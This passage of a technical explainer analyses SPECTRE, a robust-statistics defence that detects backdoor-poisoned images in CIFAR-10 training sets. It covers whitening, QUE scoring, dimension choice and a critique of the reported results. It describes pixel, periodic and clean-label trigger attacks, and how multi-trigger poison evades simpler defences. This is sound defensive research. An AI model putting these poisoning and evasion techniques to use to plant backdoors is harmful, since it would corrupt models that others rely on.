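The covariance filter needs a known mean, but estimating that mean with the mean filter requires a known covariance. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this in the 2016 paper by splitting the sample into two halves, matching each point x in one half with a point x′ in the other, and replacing the pair with (x − x′)/√2. The subtraction cancels the mean. The difference of two independent points has covariance 2Σ, so dividing by √2 restores the original covariance Σ.

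Pairing the points leaves half as many and can as much as double the poisoned fraction, since one poisoned point is enough to corrupt a pair. A class of 5,000 deer and 250 trucks gives 2,625 pairs, of which up to 250, or 9.5%, contain a truck.

The covariance filter runs on the pairs and returns an estimate Σ̂. The algorithm then multiplies the original points by Σ̂^(−1/2), applies the mean filter and converts the result back to the original units.

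Hayase and colleagues state the guarantee for clean data that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Given an ε-corrupted sample of about d²/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, the estimates satisfy the following bounds with probability at least 9/10:

- covariance: ‖I − Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε));
- mean: ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ̂ − μ)‖ = O(ε√log(1/ε)).

The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (Hayase and colleagues print the second bound without the factor Σ^(−1/2). It cannot hold in that form for every Σ, because an error in raw units grows with the scale of the data.)

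The bound on the mean is also slightly optimistic because it assumes the covariance is known. Whitening with an estimated covariance makes the covariance of the clean data only approximately the identity. The 2016 proof counts the difference as extra corruption, which gives a bound of O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)). At ε = 5%, ignoring constants, this is 0.26 instead of 0.09. A sharper proof might recover the smaller figure.

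Whitening benefits from the guarantee because it keeps the covariance error small relative to the variance in each direction. In the two-dimensional map of deer and trucks, an absolute error of 0.5 would hardly affect the east–west variance of 100 but would badly distort the north–south variance of 1, and the trucks stand out only in the north–south direction. Lai, Rao and Vempala, the other group of 2016, bound the covariance error in terms of the largest variance, so their bound would help little here.

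### How many images the guarantee requires

With d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million, even before dividing by ε², and the defender has only about 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduce the representations to k dimensions, but k²/ε² is still much larger than the number of images for any useful k.

The table compares the requirement at ε = 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms, with what 5,000 points can provide. The last two columns are standard calculations for the ordinary sample covariance of unpoisoned Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction.

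| Dimensions | Points required, k²/ε² | Covariance error from 5,000 clean points (Frobenius) | Largest variance in those points (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6.7 billion | 58 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4 million | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 1.44 million | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

At k = 60, the requirement is nearly 300 times the number of images available. Only k = 3 in the table requires fewer than 5,000 images.

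The factor k² comes from the size of the covariance matrix, not from the poison. A covariance matrix in k dimensions has about k²/2 separate entries, and estimating each from n points gives an error of about 1/√n. The total Frobenius error is therefore about k/√n, and reducing it to ε takes k²/ε² points. Diakonikolas and colleagues list the same requirement as a known bound for learning an uncorrupted Gaussian.

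Whitening could work with fewer points, since it requires an accurate variance in each direction rather than a small total error over all the entries. For clean data, the worst error in any direction shrinks like √(k/n), so a number of points proportional to k is enough. Hayase and colleagues report that Chen, Gao and Ren achieved the same dependence on the dimension for corrupted data, but with an algorithm that takes exponential time.

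There is evidence that efficient algorithms cannot match it. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart analyse statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose, such as a mean, a variance or the share of points beyond a cut-off. Many standard methods fit this description. Hayase and colleagues take the result to mean that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to succeed with about d^1.99 samples, which is more than 15 million samples for d = 4,096.

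This lower bound applies only to statistical-query algorithms, so an efficient algorithm that uses individual points in other ways could still exist. But a defender with 5,000 images has no good reason to expect that someone will find one.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With 100 dimensions and 5% contamination, d²/ε² is 4 million points, but Diakonikolas and colleagues used 20,000 in their 2017 covariance simulations. The filter's error was only about 0.0001 higher than that of the clean points' sample covariance.

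That figure excludes the error that both estimates share. With so few points, even the clean sample covariance has a Frobenius error of about 0.7. The filter removed nearly all the error caused by the poison, but it could not make up for the small sample. SPECTRE may likewise get an estimate about as good as the clean images alone would give, even well outside the range where the theorem applies. This is uncertain because the simulations used Gaussian clean data and a few simple kinds of poison, and Hayase and colleagues report that k = 60 can fail completely on real representations.

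### Accurate estimates can leave poison in place

Even with unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only accurate estimates of μ and Σ, not that the algorithm identifies every poisoned point. The second algorithm in the 2016 paper, for example, can estimate the mean without classifying points. It uses convex optimisation to find weights for the points, none larger than 1/((1 − ε)n), that make the weighted covariance close to that of clean data. The weighted average is then a good estimate of the mean, whichever points were poisoned.

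The filter does delete points, but it stops once the remaining poison has little effect on the variance. How much poison can remain depends on how far it lies from the clean data. Suppose that the defender knows the clean covariance, the filter tolerates a variance 10% too high, and the poison has the same spread as 5,000 clean images. The decomposition of the variance then gives the number of poisoned images that fit within the tolerance:

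| Distance between the clean and poisoned means | Poisoned images that can remain |
|---|---|
| 7 standard deviations | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 56 |
| 2 standard deviations | 131 |

A filter with a stricter tolerance than 10% would start to delete clean images, because at k = 60 chance alone raises the largest variance of 5,000 clean points by about 20%.

In the single-pixel attack on "deer", 15 poisoned trucks had almost no effect, but 125 installed a backdoor that worked more often than not. So ten leftover images at seven standard deviations (roughly the separation calculated for the aeroplanes labelled "bird") would probably be harmless. But 131 images at two standard deviations could support a working backdoor and still leave an excellent estimate of the mean, shifted by only 0.05 standard deviations.

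A better filter would not fully solve this, because two clouds only two standard deviations apart overlap heavily. Even if a defender knew the exact direction between them and deleted 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, starting with the most extreme, this would remove only about half of the poisoned images.

The filter can also delete genuine data. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two leading principal directions reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding artificial points ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it. It removed most of the artificial points but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data set contained only four people from Turkey, so they were statistical outliers. The filter could also remove an unusual but correctly labelled photograph of a deer.

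The filter's estimates are therefore more useful to a defender than its list of deleted images. With a good estimate of the clean covariance, the defender can whiten the whole class and rescore every image, including those the filter kept.

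## How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE, short for Spectral Poison ExCision Through Robust Estimation, changes how the defender scores the images and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone. For one class, with an assumed number of poisoned images and a number of dimensions k, Hayase and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the mean representation and find the k directions in which the class varies most.
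2. Replace each representation with its k coordinates along those directions.
3. Run the robust estimator on these points to get an estimated clean mean μ̂ and clean covariance Σ̂.
4. Whiten every point in the class, h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
5. Give each whitened point a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

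Steps 1 and 2 still choose directions by their variance in the contaminated data, but the direction that separates the poison no longer has to come first. It can be anywhere among the first k, and k can be 50 or 100. In theory, it should help to estimate the leading directions robustly as well, or to split the class in two and project each half onto directions found from the other half, so that the directions do not overfit the data. Hayase and colleagues tried both and saw no improvement.

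Step 4 scores every point in the class, including those that the filter inside the robust estimator deleted. An unusual deer image among the deleted points can therefore stay in the training set if its final score is low.

The factor of 1.5 in step 6 comes from Tran and colleagues, and the results do not depend much on it. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of deletions in three pixel attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images. Once they had deleted as many images as there were poisoned ones, deleting more removed little additional poison. SPECTRE therefore ranks most of the poison it can find at the top, and the extra 50% of deletions is a safety margin.

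### Whitening the deer and the trucks

Suppose the trucks on the two-dimensional map lie 8 units north of the deer instead of 6. Both clouds still have the covariance matrix diag(100, 1), which means a variance of 100 from east to west and 1 from north to south. The poison fraction ε is 0.05, which corresponds to 263 trucks and 5,000 deer.

The trucks raise the north–south variance of the class by ε(1 − ε) × 8² = 3.04, from 1 to 4.04. The table compares the raw points with the same points whitened in two ways.

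| | East–west variance | North–south variance | Distance between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 100 | 4.04 | 8 |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 4.04 | 8 |
| Whitened with the covariance of all points | 1 | 1 | 3.98 |

Only whitening with the clean covariance makes north–south the direction of greatest variance, and the trucks then lie 8 standard deviations out along it.

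Whitening also brings the example closer to meeting the conditions of Tran and colleagues' guarantee. Their lemma requires a distance of about 110 units on the raw map but only about 11 after whitening, because the standard deviation in the widest direction falls from 10 to 1. The trucks' distance after whitening is only 8, so the guarantee still doesn't cover them, even though two bell-shaped clouds 8 standard deviations apart hardly overlap.

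### Whitening with the contaminated covariance

In the last row of the table, the defender uses the ordinary covariance of the class instead of a robust estimate, and the distance between the means falls by half.

Let Δ be the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and suppose both groups have the same covariance Σ. The distance between the means in clean standard deviations is δ, where δ² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. After whitening with Σ, the class has variance 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ² along the line between the two means and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

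Whitening with the contaminated covariance gives the same distances as whitening twice, first with Σ and then with the covariance of the result. The second whitening changes only lengths along the line between the means, which it divides by the square root of 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ². The squared distance between the means is therefore

δ² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²)

which is 64/4.04 = 15.8 in the example, or a distance of 3.98. As δ grows, the expression approaches 1/(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 21 for ε = 0.05. However far out the trucks lie, whitening with the contaminated covariance never puts them more than 4.6 units from the deer. The further the poison lies from the clean data, the more it inflates the covariance that the defender then divides by.

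With variance 1 in every direction, the defender can no longer use variance to pick out north, and has only each point's distance from the centre to go on. The smaller distance between the clouds does no harm by itself, because each cloud's own north–south spread also halves. The clouds are still 8 of their own standard deviations apart, so a defender who knew to look north would find the trucks at once.

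That would be enough in two dimensions, but not in 100. With 98 more whitened directions in which deer and trucks do not differ, the squared length of a clean point has a standard deviation of about 14, and the trucks' average is only 14 higher than the deer's. With the clean covariance, the trucks' average is 64 higher than the deer's. The next table gives the approximate share of the trucks that a defender would delete by removing the 394 highest-scoring images (1.5 × 263), assuming all the clouds are bell-shaped.

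| Covariance used for whitening | Score | Trucks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All points | Squared length | 28% |
| Clean points | Squared length | 96% |
| Clean points | Squared distance along the top direction | practically all |

The filter usually leaves some poison behind, so a robust estimate falls between the two covariances, but it does not have to be perfect. If the filter removed four-fifths of the trucks and kept all the deer, the remaining 53 trucks would raise the estimated north–south variance to 1.66. Whitening with that estimate would put the trucks 6.2 units from the deer and give the whole class a north–south variance of about 2.4, still easily the largest in any direction.

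Hayase and colleagues checked on real representations that robust whitening is necessary. One of their tests used a two-way periodic attack, which adds a faint wave pattern over the whole image, horizontal in half of the poisoned images and vertical in the other half. The full method removed 124 of the 125 poisoned images, while two versions without robust whitening removed none.

### The QUE score

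After whitening, the defender could rank the points by squared length, which treats all k directions equally, or by squared distance along the top direction alone. The QUE score is a compromise between the two. Let Σ̃ be the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the whole class, poison included. The score of image i is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / tr Q, with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

where I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and α is a number that the defender chooses. The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue x with eˣ.

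The formula is simpler in terms of the principal directions of the whitened class. If direction j has variance λⱼ, and λ₁ is the largest, then the QUE score is a weighted average of the point's squared coordinates, with weights proportional to

exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

The clean data should have variance 1 in every direction, so λⱼ − 1 is the excess variance, which the defender suspects comes from poison. A direction with no excess gets weight 1, and the direction with the most excess gets e^α. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55 and a direction with half as much excess a weight of about 7.

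At α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction, and the score becomes the one Tran and colleagues use, but computed on whitened data.

The example has only two directions, and only north–south has any excess. At α = 4, north–south gets 98.2% of the weight and east–west gets 1.8%. In whitened coordinates, a truck at the centre of the poisoned cloud is at (0, 8), while an unusual deer that was 50 units east of the centre on the raw map is at (5, 0).

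| Whitened position | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at (0, 8) | 32 | 63 | 64 |
| Unusual deer at (5, 0) | 12.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

Without whitening, this deer's spectral score would have been 2,500 and the truck's about 0. Even with whitening, the defender would almost certainly delete an unusual deer at (0, 5), which would score about 25 at α = 4. The extra deletions fall mainly on clean images that differ from the rest in the same way as the poison does.

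α = ∞ looks best in this example because all the poison lies in one direction. An attacker can spread the poison over two directions by using two triggers. Suppose that 130 trucks lie 8 standard deviations from the deer in one whitened direction and another 120 lie 8 standard deviations away in a perpendicular direction. The larger group produces slightly more excess variance, so α = ∞ uses only that group's direction, giving its trucks a score of 64 and the other 120 a score of 0. With α = 4, the two directions get weights of about 55 and 40, and the two groups score about 37 and 27, both far above nearly all the deer.

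Setting α = 4 also loses little when there is only one direction to find. In the 100-dimensional version of the example, the top direction still has 55 times the weight of each other direction, and a defender would delete nearly all the trucks.

### Where the score comes from

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) developed QUE scoring for robust mean estimation in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. Earlier filters looked for outliers along one direction at a time, so an adversary could force up to d rounds of filtering by spreading the outliers over d perpendicular directions. Dong and colleagues wanted a score that accounted for all the suspicious directions at once.

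They represent a set of weighted directions by a matrix U, whose eigenvectors are the directions and whose eigenvalues are the weights, which add up to 1. They then choose the U that maximises

α · tr(UΣ) + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

The first term is larger when the weight is on directions of high variance, and the second, the entropy, is larger when the weight is spread out. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the entropy of a quantum system, but the method has no other connection to quantum mechanics.

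The weights w₁, …, w_d are chosen to maximise the sum of αwⱼλⱼ − wⱼ log wⱼ, subject to a total weight of 1. Setting the derivatives equal to one another gives weights proportional to exp(αλⱼ), which explains the matrix exponential. A filter that uses a refined version of this score needs only on the order of (log d)² rounds, and its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set.

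Dong and colleagues also tested the score as a way to rank outliers. One of their data sets closely resembles a pixel attack. They took the red channel of about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and set one pixel to a fixed value in about 500 of them, using a different pixel and value for each group of images. On this data, on synthetic data and on numerical representations of words, QUE scores ranked outliers better than either squared length or the top direction for a wide range of α. The best α was lower when the synthetic outliers occupied more directions. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 as a rule of thumb, so Hayase and colleagues did not have to tune the value on their own attacks.

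For the images, Dong and colleagues whitened with the covariance of about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images, which were clean. SPECTRE's defender has no such images, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the covariance instead. The 2019 algorithm could not provide this estimate because it estimates only a mean. Dong and colleagues left extending it to covariances for later work.

SPECTRE also changes the formula for ranking outliers. Dong and colleagues use exp(αΣ̃/‖Σ̃‖₂), whereas Hayase and colleagues subtract the identity from Σ̃ and 1 from the divisor, which is the largest eigenvalue. Subtracting the identity has no effect by itself, because it multiplies Q and its trace by the same number. The smaller divisor does have an effect, especially for weak signatures. If the top direction has variance 1.3 and the others have variance 1, the 2019 formula with α = 4 gives the top direction 2.5 times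 the weight of each of the others, while SPECTRE gives it 55 times the weight.

The drawback is that SPECTRE gives the top direction the same weight whether its excess variance is small or large. In 100 dimensions, chance can give 5,000 clean points a variance of 1.3 in some direction, and that direction would also get 55 times the weight. If the whitened data have variance exactly 1 in every direction, the divisor is zero and the score is undefined.

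*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) again uses the score with trusted data, adapting it to look for anomalous behaviour in language models. The anomalies need not be rare in this setting, whereas SPECTRE assumes that they are rare and that no trusted data is available.

### Comparing values of α

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of α on three pixel attacks. In an m-way attack, the attacker divides the poisoned images into m groups and gives each group its own trigger pixel. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after the deletions.

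| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No other value beat α = 4 in any of the three attacks, although some tied with it. The two extreme values each failed in at least one attack. Any value from 2 to 8 would have been reasonable, which supports Hayase and colleagues' claim that the exact value matters little. However, they tested only three attacks and trained only one poisoned network for each.

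In the one-way attack, α = ∞ left 118 of the 500 poisoned images, even though the attack used only one trigger. Unlike the poison in the deer and truck example, real poison does not have the same covariance as the clean data. In this attack, the whitened poisoned images varied a great deal in many directions. That variation pulled the top direction away from the line between the two means, and Hayase and colleagues measured an angle of 35.7° between them. It also made the poisoned vectors unusually long, so squared length alone missed only 3.

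In the three-way attack with 62 poisoned images, the poison had high variance in one direction and fairly low variance in the others. Scoring images by squared length counted that direction equally with dozens of uninformative ones, and missed 22 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues conclude that a strong signature spreads over many directions and a weak one over few, and that α = 4 works for both.

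The SPECTRE paper does not analyse the two-way attack in the same way. The poor result for α = ∞ may have the same cause as in the example with two groups of trucks, where the top direction belonged mainly to one group. The numbers also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The table of α values shows 30 poisoned images left at α = 4, but in the full results for a two-way pixel attack of the same size, SPECTRE removes 237 of 250, which leaves 13.

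### Choosing the number of dimensions

SPECTRE can fail if k is too small or too large. If k is too small, the projection discards the direction that separates the poison from the clean data. In the example, k = 1 would keep only the east–west coordinate, and whitening could not then reveal the trucks. If k is too large, the projection keeps some directions in which the clean data have many extreme values, and these distort the robust estimates.

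SPECTRE needs incompatible values of k to detect two of the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested. The value must be at least about 85 for a two-way pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, but at most about 55 for a clean-label attack with 500 images distorted by an image generator (a generative adversarial network, or GAN).

A defender cannot choose k by counting how much poison each value removes, since that would require knowing which images are poisoned. Instead, Hayase and colleagues try a range of values and check how much the deletions changed the class:

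1. Run SPECTRE with the given k and set aside the images it would delete.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the images that remain.
3. Whiten the whole class with it, including the images set aside.
4. Compute the QUE scores of all the images and take their mean.

They keep the k with the highest mean. (The published pseudocode leaves out the centring in step 3. An implementation needs it, because otherwise the mean of the class would dominate the scores.)

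The mean QUE score is a weighted average of the variances λⱼ, with most of the weight on the largest. It is high when the full class varies much more in some direction than the remaining images do. This happens if the deleted images were the poison, because deleting them removes the variance they added.

In the example, the procedure chooses k correctly. With k = 1, SPECTRE deletes the 394 images furthest east and west. Almost all of these are deer, and the mean score is about 1.5. With k = 2, it deletes all 263 trucks and the 131 deer furthest north or south, and the mean score is about 4.7. The defender picks k = 2 without needing to know which images show trucks.

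Under the formula, the mean score also tends to fall if k is larger than necessary. Each additional direction with variance 1 has a small weight, but together these weights reduce the top direction's share. In the version with 100 dimensions, SPECTRE would again delete all the trucks, but the mean score would be only about 2.3. The procedure therefore tends to select a small k that is still large enough to include the signature. This preference is sensible because extra dimensions can harm the estimator, although Hayase and colleagues do not mention the preference.

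The score for k = 1 was 1.5, even though that direction held no useful signature. This is a weakness of the score. Deleting the most extreme points from any dataset lowers its variance, which raises the score, and the effect is larger when the data has more extreme values than a normal distribution. A high mean score is therefore evidence that the deleted images were unusual, and only indirectly that someone had poisoned them.

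In practice, the procedure did almost as well as an oracle that knew which images were poisoned and picked the best k for each attack:

| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The averages for the fixed values look tolerable, but an attacker would aim for the worst cases. The figure of 87.1% fits only if 27 of 31 or 54 of 62 poisoned images were caught, so at most 8 got through in that case. The comparison must leave out some of the weakest attacks, because SPECTRE found no poison in several attacks with 15 or 31 poisoned images. Most of those attacks hardly produced a working backdoor.

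The search adds computation because each k requires another run of the robust estimator. Hayase and colleagues find the leading eigenvector of the covariance filter's large matrix by computing the matrix's products with individual vectors, without building the matrix itself. They report that this made the filter several orders of magnitude faster. Running all the defences in their experiments, including those they compared SPECTRE with, took about 200 CPU core-hours, while training and retraining the networks took about 100 hours on GPUs.

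### Finding the target class

So far we have assumed the defender knows that the target class is "deer". To find the target class, Hayase and colleagues run the same search on all ten classes and choose the class and k with the highest mean QUE score. The reasoning is the same as for choosing k. In a class without poison, the deleted images are only the tails of the clean data, so whitening with the covariance of the remaining images should leave no direction with a very large variance.

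Choosing the class with the highest score identified the poisoned class in every tested attack with a success rate above 33%. But one of the ten classes always has the highest score, even when the data contain no poison, and the procedure has no threshold for classifying all ten as clean.

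## What SPECTRE achieved in its authors' tests

Hayase and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". Their results for trucks labelled "deer" nearly support this, but SPECTRE clearly fails on some of the other pairs of classes reported in an appendix.

### The experiments

All the tests use CIFAR-10 and a 32-layer residual network, set up as in Tran and colleagues' experiments. The target class contains 5,000 clean images and between 15 and 500 poisoned ones. The tests cover three kinds of attack.

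The pixel attacks use one, two or three trigger pixels. Each poisoned truck image carries only one of them, but at test time the attacker puts all of them in the same image, which makes the trigger stronger. The training procedure flips and shifts images at random, so a trigger pixel can end up in any of 162 positions, or about 16% of the image. The network therefore probably learns to respond to the pixel's colour in many places.

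The trigger in the periodic attacks is a faint wave pattern that repeats every four pixels. When an attack uses two waves, the attacker again combines them at test time.

The clean-label attacks distort real pictures of deer in one of three ways. The ℓ2 version adds a distortion of limited overall size, calculated to mislead a network. The ℓ∞ version limits the change to each pixel value instead. The third version uses an image generator (a GAN) to blend the deer with another class. The attacker then adds a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels to each corner, so that random cropping can't remove the trigger.

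Hayase and colleagues compare SPECTRE with the top-direction method of Tran and colleagues and with 2-means clustering. They give every method the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess. The clustering method also uses an oracle to choose which cluster to delete from.

The oracle helps less than it might seem to, because the filter then deletes images from that cluster at random. If one cluster contained all 250 poisoned trucks and 2,000 clean deer, deleting 375 of its images at random would remove only about 42 of the trucks. Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to assess the suspect cluster as a whole, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well their full method would have done.

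### Trucks labelled "deer"

The table shows attack success rates for some of the pixel and periodic attacks. The last three columns are for networks retrained after filtering.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Top direction | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
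| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| One wave | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

The main comparison covers 15 pixel and periodic attacks, with 125, 250 or 500 poisoned images each. After SPECTRE, the attack success rate never exceeded 0.4%. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%, so the low success rates were not due to a generally poor classifier.

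SPECTRE usually missed some poisoned images. It missed 10 of the 500 poisoned truck images in the largest three-pixel attack and 7 of 500 in each of the largest periodic attacks, which were too few to install a backdoor.

The top-direction method did worst against the periodic attacks, making almost no difference to any of them. These attacks are also strong. With 125 images, a single wave worked 91% of the time, compared with 63% for a single pixel. This result differs from the experiments of Tran and colleagues, where the strongest backdoors were the easiest to detect. A network can rely heavily on a trigger whose signature lies outside the direction of greatest variance.

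Hayase and colleagues also checked how much having to estimate the clean covariance hurt detection of the three-pixel attack with 500 images. They whitened the representations once with the true covariance of the clean images, which a real defender would not know, and once with the robust estimate. Both methods let them separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, although the raw representations showed no separation along the top eight principal directions.

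### Clean-label attacks

For the clean-label attacks, they counted the poisoned images that each method removed but did not retrain the network. They used the attack inventors' published code, which has no retraining step.

| Version | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by top direction | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
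| ℓ2 | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ2 | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine attacks of the main comparison, each of which used 62, 125 or 250 poisoned images. The missing retraining runs hardly matter for SPECTRE, because a network can't learn a trigger from images that are no longer in the training set. They matter more for the other two methods. For example, it is unclear whether the backdoor would have survived after the top-direction method removed 47 of the 250 GAN images.

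SPECTRE's most impressive result in the paper may be its detection of all 62 poisoned images in the ℓ2 attack, which made up only about 1.2% of the class. Those images were enough to install a backdoor that worked 86% of the time, while 62 truck images marked with a single pixel achieved only 33%.

SPECTRE removed all 125 poisoned images in the ℓ2 attack, but so did whitening with the ordinary covariance, computed with the poison included. Whitening and the QUE score were therefore enough in this case, without the robust estimate. The robust estimate made a much larger difference in the pixel and periodic attacks.

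### One training run per attack

Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned data set. For the pixel and periodic attacks, they then retrained once for each defence. They report no repeat runs, so the tables do not show how much the results would change with a different random starting point.

The results without a defence suggest that these figures could change a lot. The two-pixel attack with 125 poisoned truck images worked only 11% of the time, while the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks with the same number of images both worked more than 60% of the time. The GAN attack worked better with 125 images (68%) than with 250 (58%) or 500 (63%). The choice of test images can't explain such differences, because the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points even if the tests used only the 1,000 truck images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

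In the attack with 125 two-pixel trucks, the success rate rose from 11% to 33% after clustering removed 187 images. Removing such a small part of the class should not help the attacker much, so most of the rise is probably chance. For weak attacks, the success rates of two training runs on nearly the same data seem to differ by 20 percentage points or more.

A swing of that size is still far too small to explain the difference between 88.0% and 0.1% in the attack with 250 single-pixel trucks. The removal counts also suggest that the difference is real, since SPECTRE removed 249 of those trucks, more than twice as many as the top-direction method. SPECTRE is also unlikely to have been lucky in all 24 attacks of the main comparison.

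The single runs don't rule out an occasional failure. If SPECTRE failed in one training run out of ten, it would have about an 8% chance of passing all of 24 independent tests. The actual tests were not independent, because most used the same source class, and all used the same target class and almost the same network.

Tamang trained five networks for each setting. The AUROC of the spectral score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of at most 0.007 between runs, so detection may vary less than attack success does. However, his trigger is larger than a single pixel and much easier to learn, so this may not hold for single-pixel triggers. A single run would also have had a 60% chance of missing the false alarms that clustering raised on clean data.

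Repeating all the training and retraining four more times would have taken only about two days on the same eight-GPU server.

### Other pairs of classes

The choice of source and target class also affects the results, as tests of the top-direction method suggest. In the tests by Hayase and colleagues, the method failed to remove 147 of the 250 truck images with a single-pixel trigger, far more than in any experiment with 250 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues published.

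The main comparison uses trucks labelled "deer", a pair of classes on which spectral signatures does unusually badly. Tran and colleagues did not include this pair among the eight they tested. When they labelled horses "deer", at most one of the 250 poisoned images remained after filtering. The shape of the trigger may explain part of the difference, but even their two published examples with a single-pixel trigger, aeroplanes labelled "bird" and cars labelled "cat", left only 57 and 24 poisoned images.

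In an appendix, Hayase and colleagues report pixel attacks on other pairs, which they identify by the numbers of the CIFAR-10 classes. SPECTRE did much worse in three of the attacks with three trigger pixels:

| Source and target | Poisoned images | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer labelled "car" (4→1) | 125 | 0 | 34.6% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" (5→3) | 125 | 1 | 66.8% |
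| Aeroplanes labelled "truck" (0→9) | 500 | 374 | 57.6% |

In the first attack, SPECTRE deleted only clean images, and the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the triggered test images. In the second, it left 124 poisoned dog images in the training data, and the backdoor worked two-thirds of the time.

In the third attack, SPECTRE removed three-quarters of the poison, but the 126 poisoned aeroplanes it left were enough to produce an attack success rate of 58%. This is close to the 62% that 125 trucks with the same kind of trigger produced in the main experiments without any defence.

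These results contradict the claim in the abstract, unless "the benchmark backdoor attacks" means only the attacks in the main tables. The test of SPECTRE's procedure for choosing k can't have included the three attacks above, because it removed at least 87.1% of the poison in every attack it covered, and the removal rates for these three were 0%, 0.8% and 74.8%.

Hayase and colleagues suggest that the representations of clean and poisoned images merge earlier in the network for these pairs. This is plausible, because the network has to give both groups the same label, however different their representations are in the early layers. If the two groups have already merged at the layer the defender records, a better estimate of the clean covariance won't help, because whitening can only enlarge a difference that already exists.

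If this explanation is right, an earlier layer should still separate the two groups, and the defender would have to choose a layer as well as a number of dimensions. An earlier layer is not always better, though, because the trigger doesn't stand out in the raw pixels.

It is hard to say which pairs are vulnerable. Dogs and cats look alike, which might make them easy for a network to merge, but deer and cars do not look alike. With only one training run per attack, some of the failures could also be due to chance. A second run on the same pairs would help show whether they were.

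The paper also contains some apparent slips, none of which changes the main result. One description swaps the source and target classes, so readers who want to repeat an experiment should check which images the attacker altered. The success rates without a defence are identical for cars labelled "horse" (1→7) and birds labelled "dog" (2→5). Two separate attacks are unlikely to match exactly, so this is probably a copying error, and the true figures for at least one of the pairs are unknown. The attack with 250 single-pixel trucks has a success rate of 89.0% in one table and 89.4% in another.

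SPECTRE also had mixed results in an independent test. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to training sets condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison for photographs of house numbers, but not for CIFAR-10 or STL10, two collections of object photographs.

### Attackers who ignore the defence

None of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade SPECTRE, which uses many directions at once. Some attacks used two or three triggers, which helps the poison evade the top-direction method.

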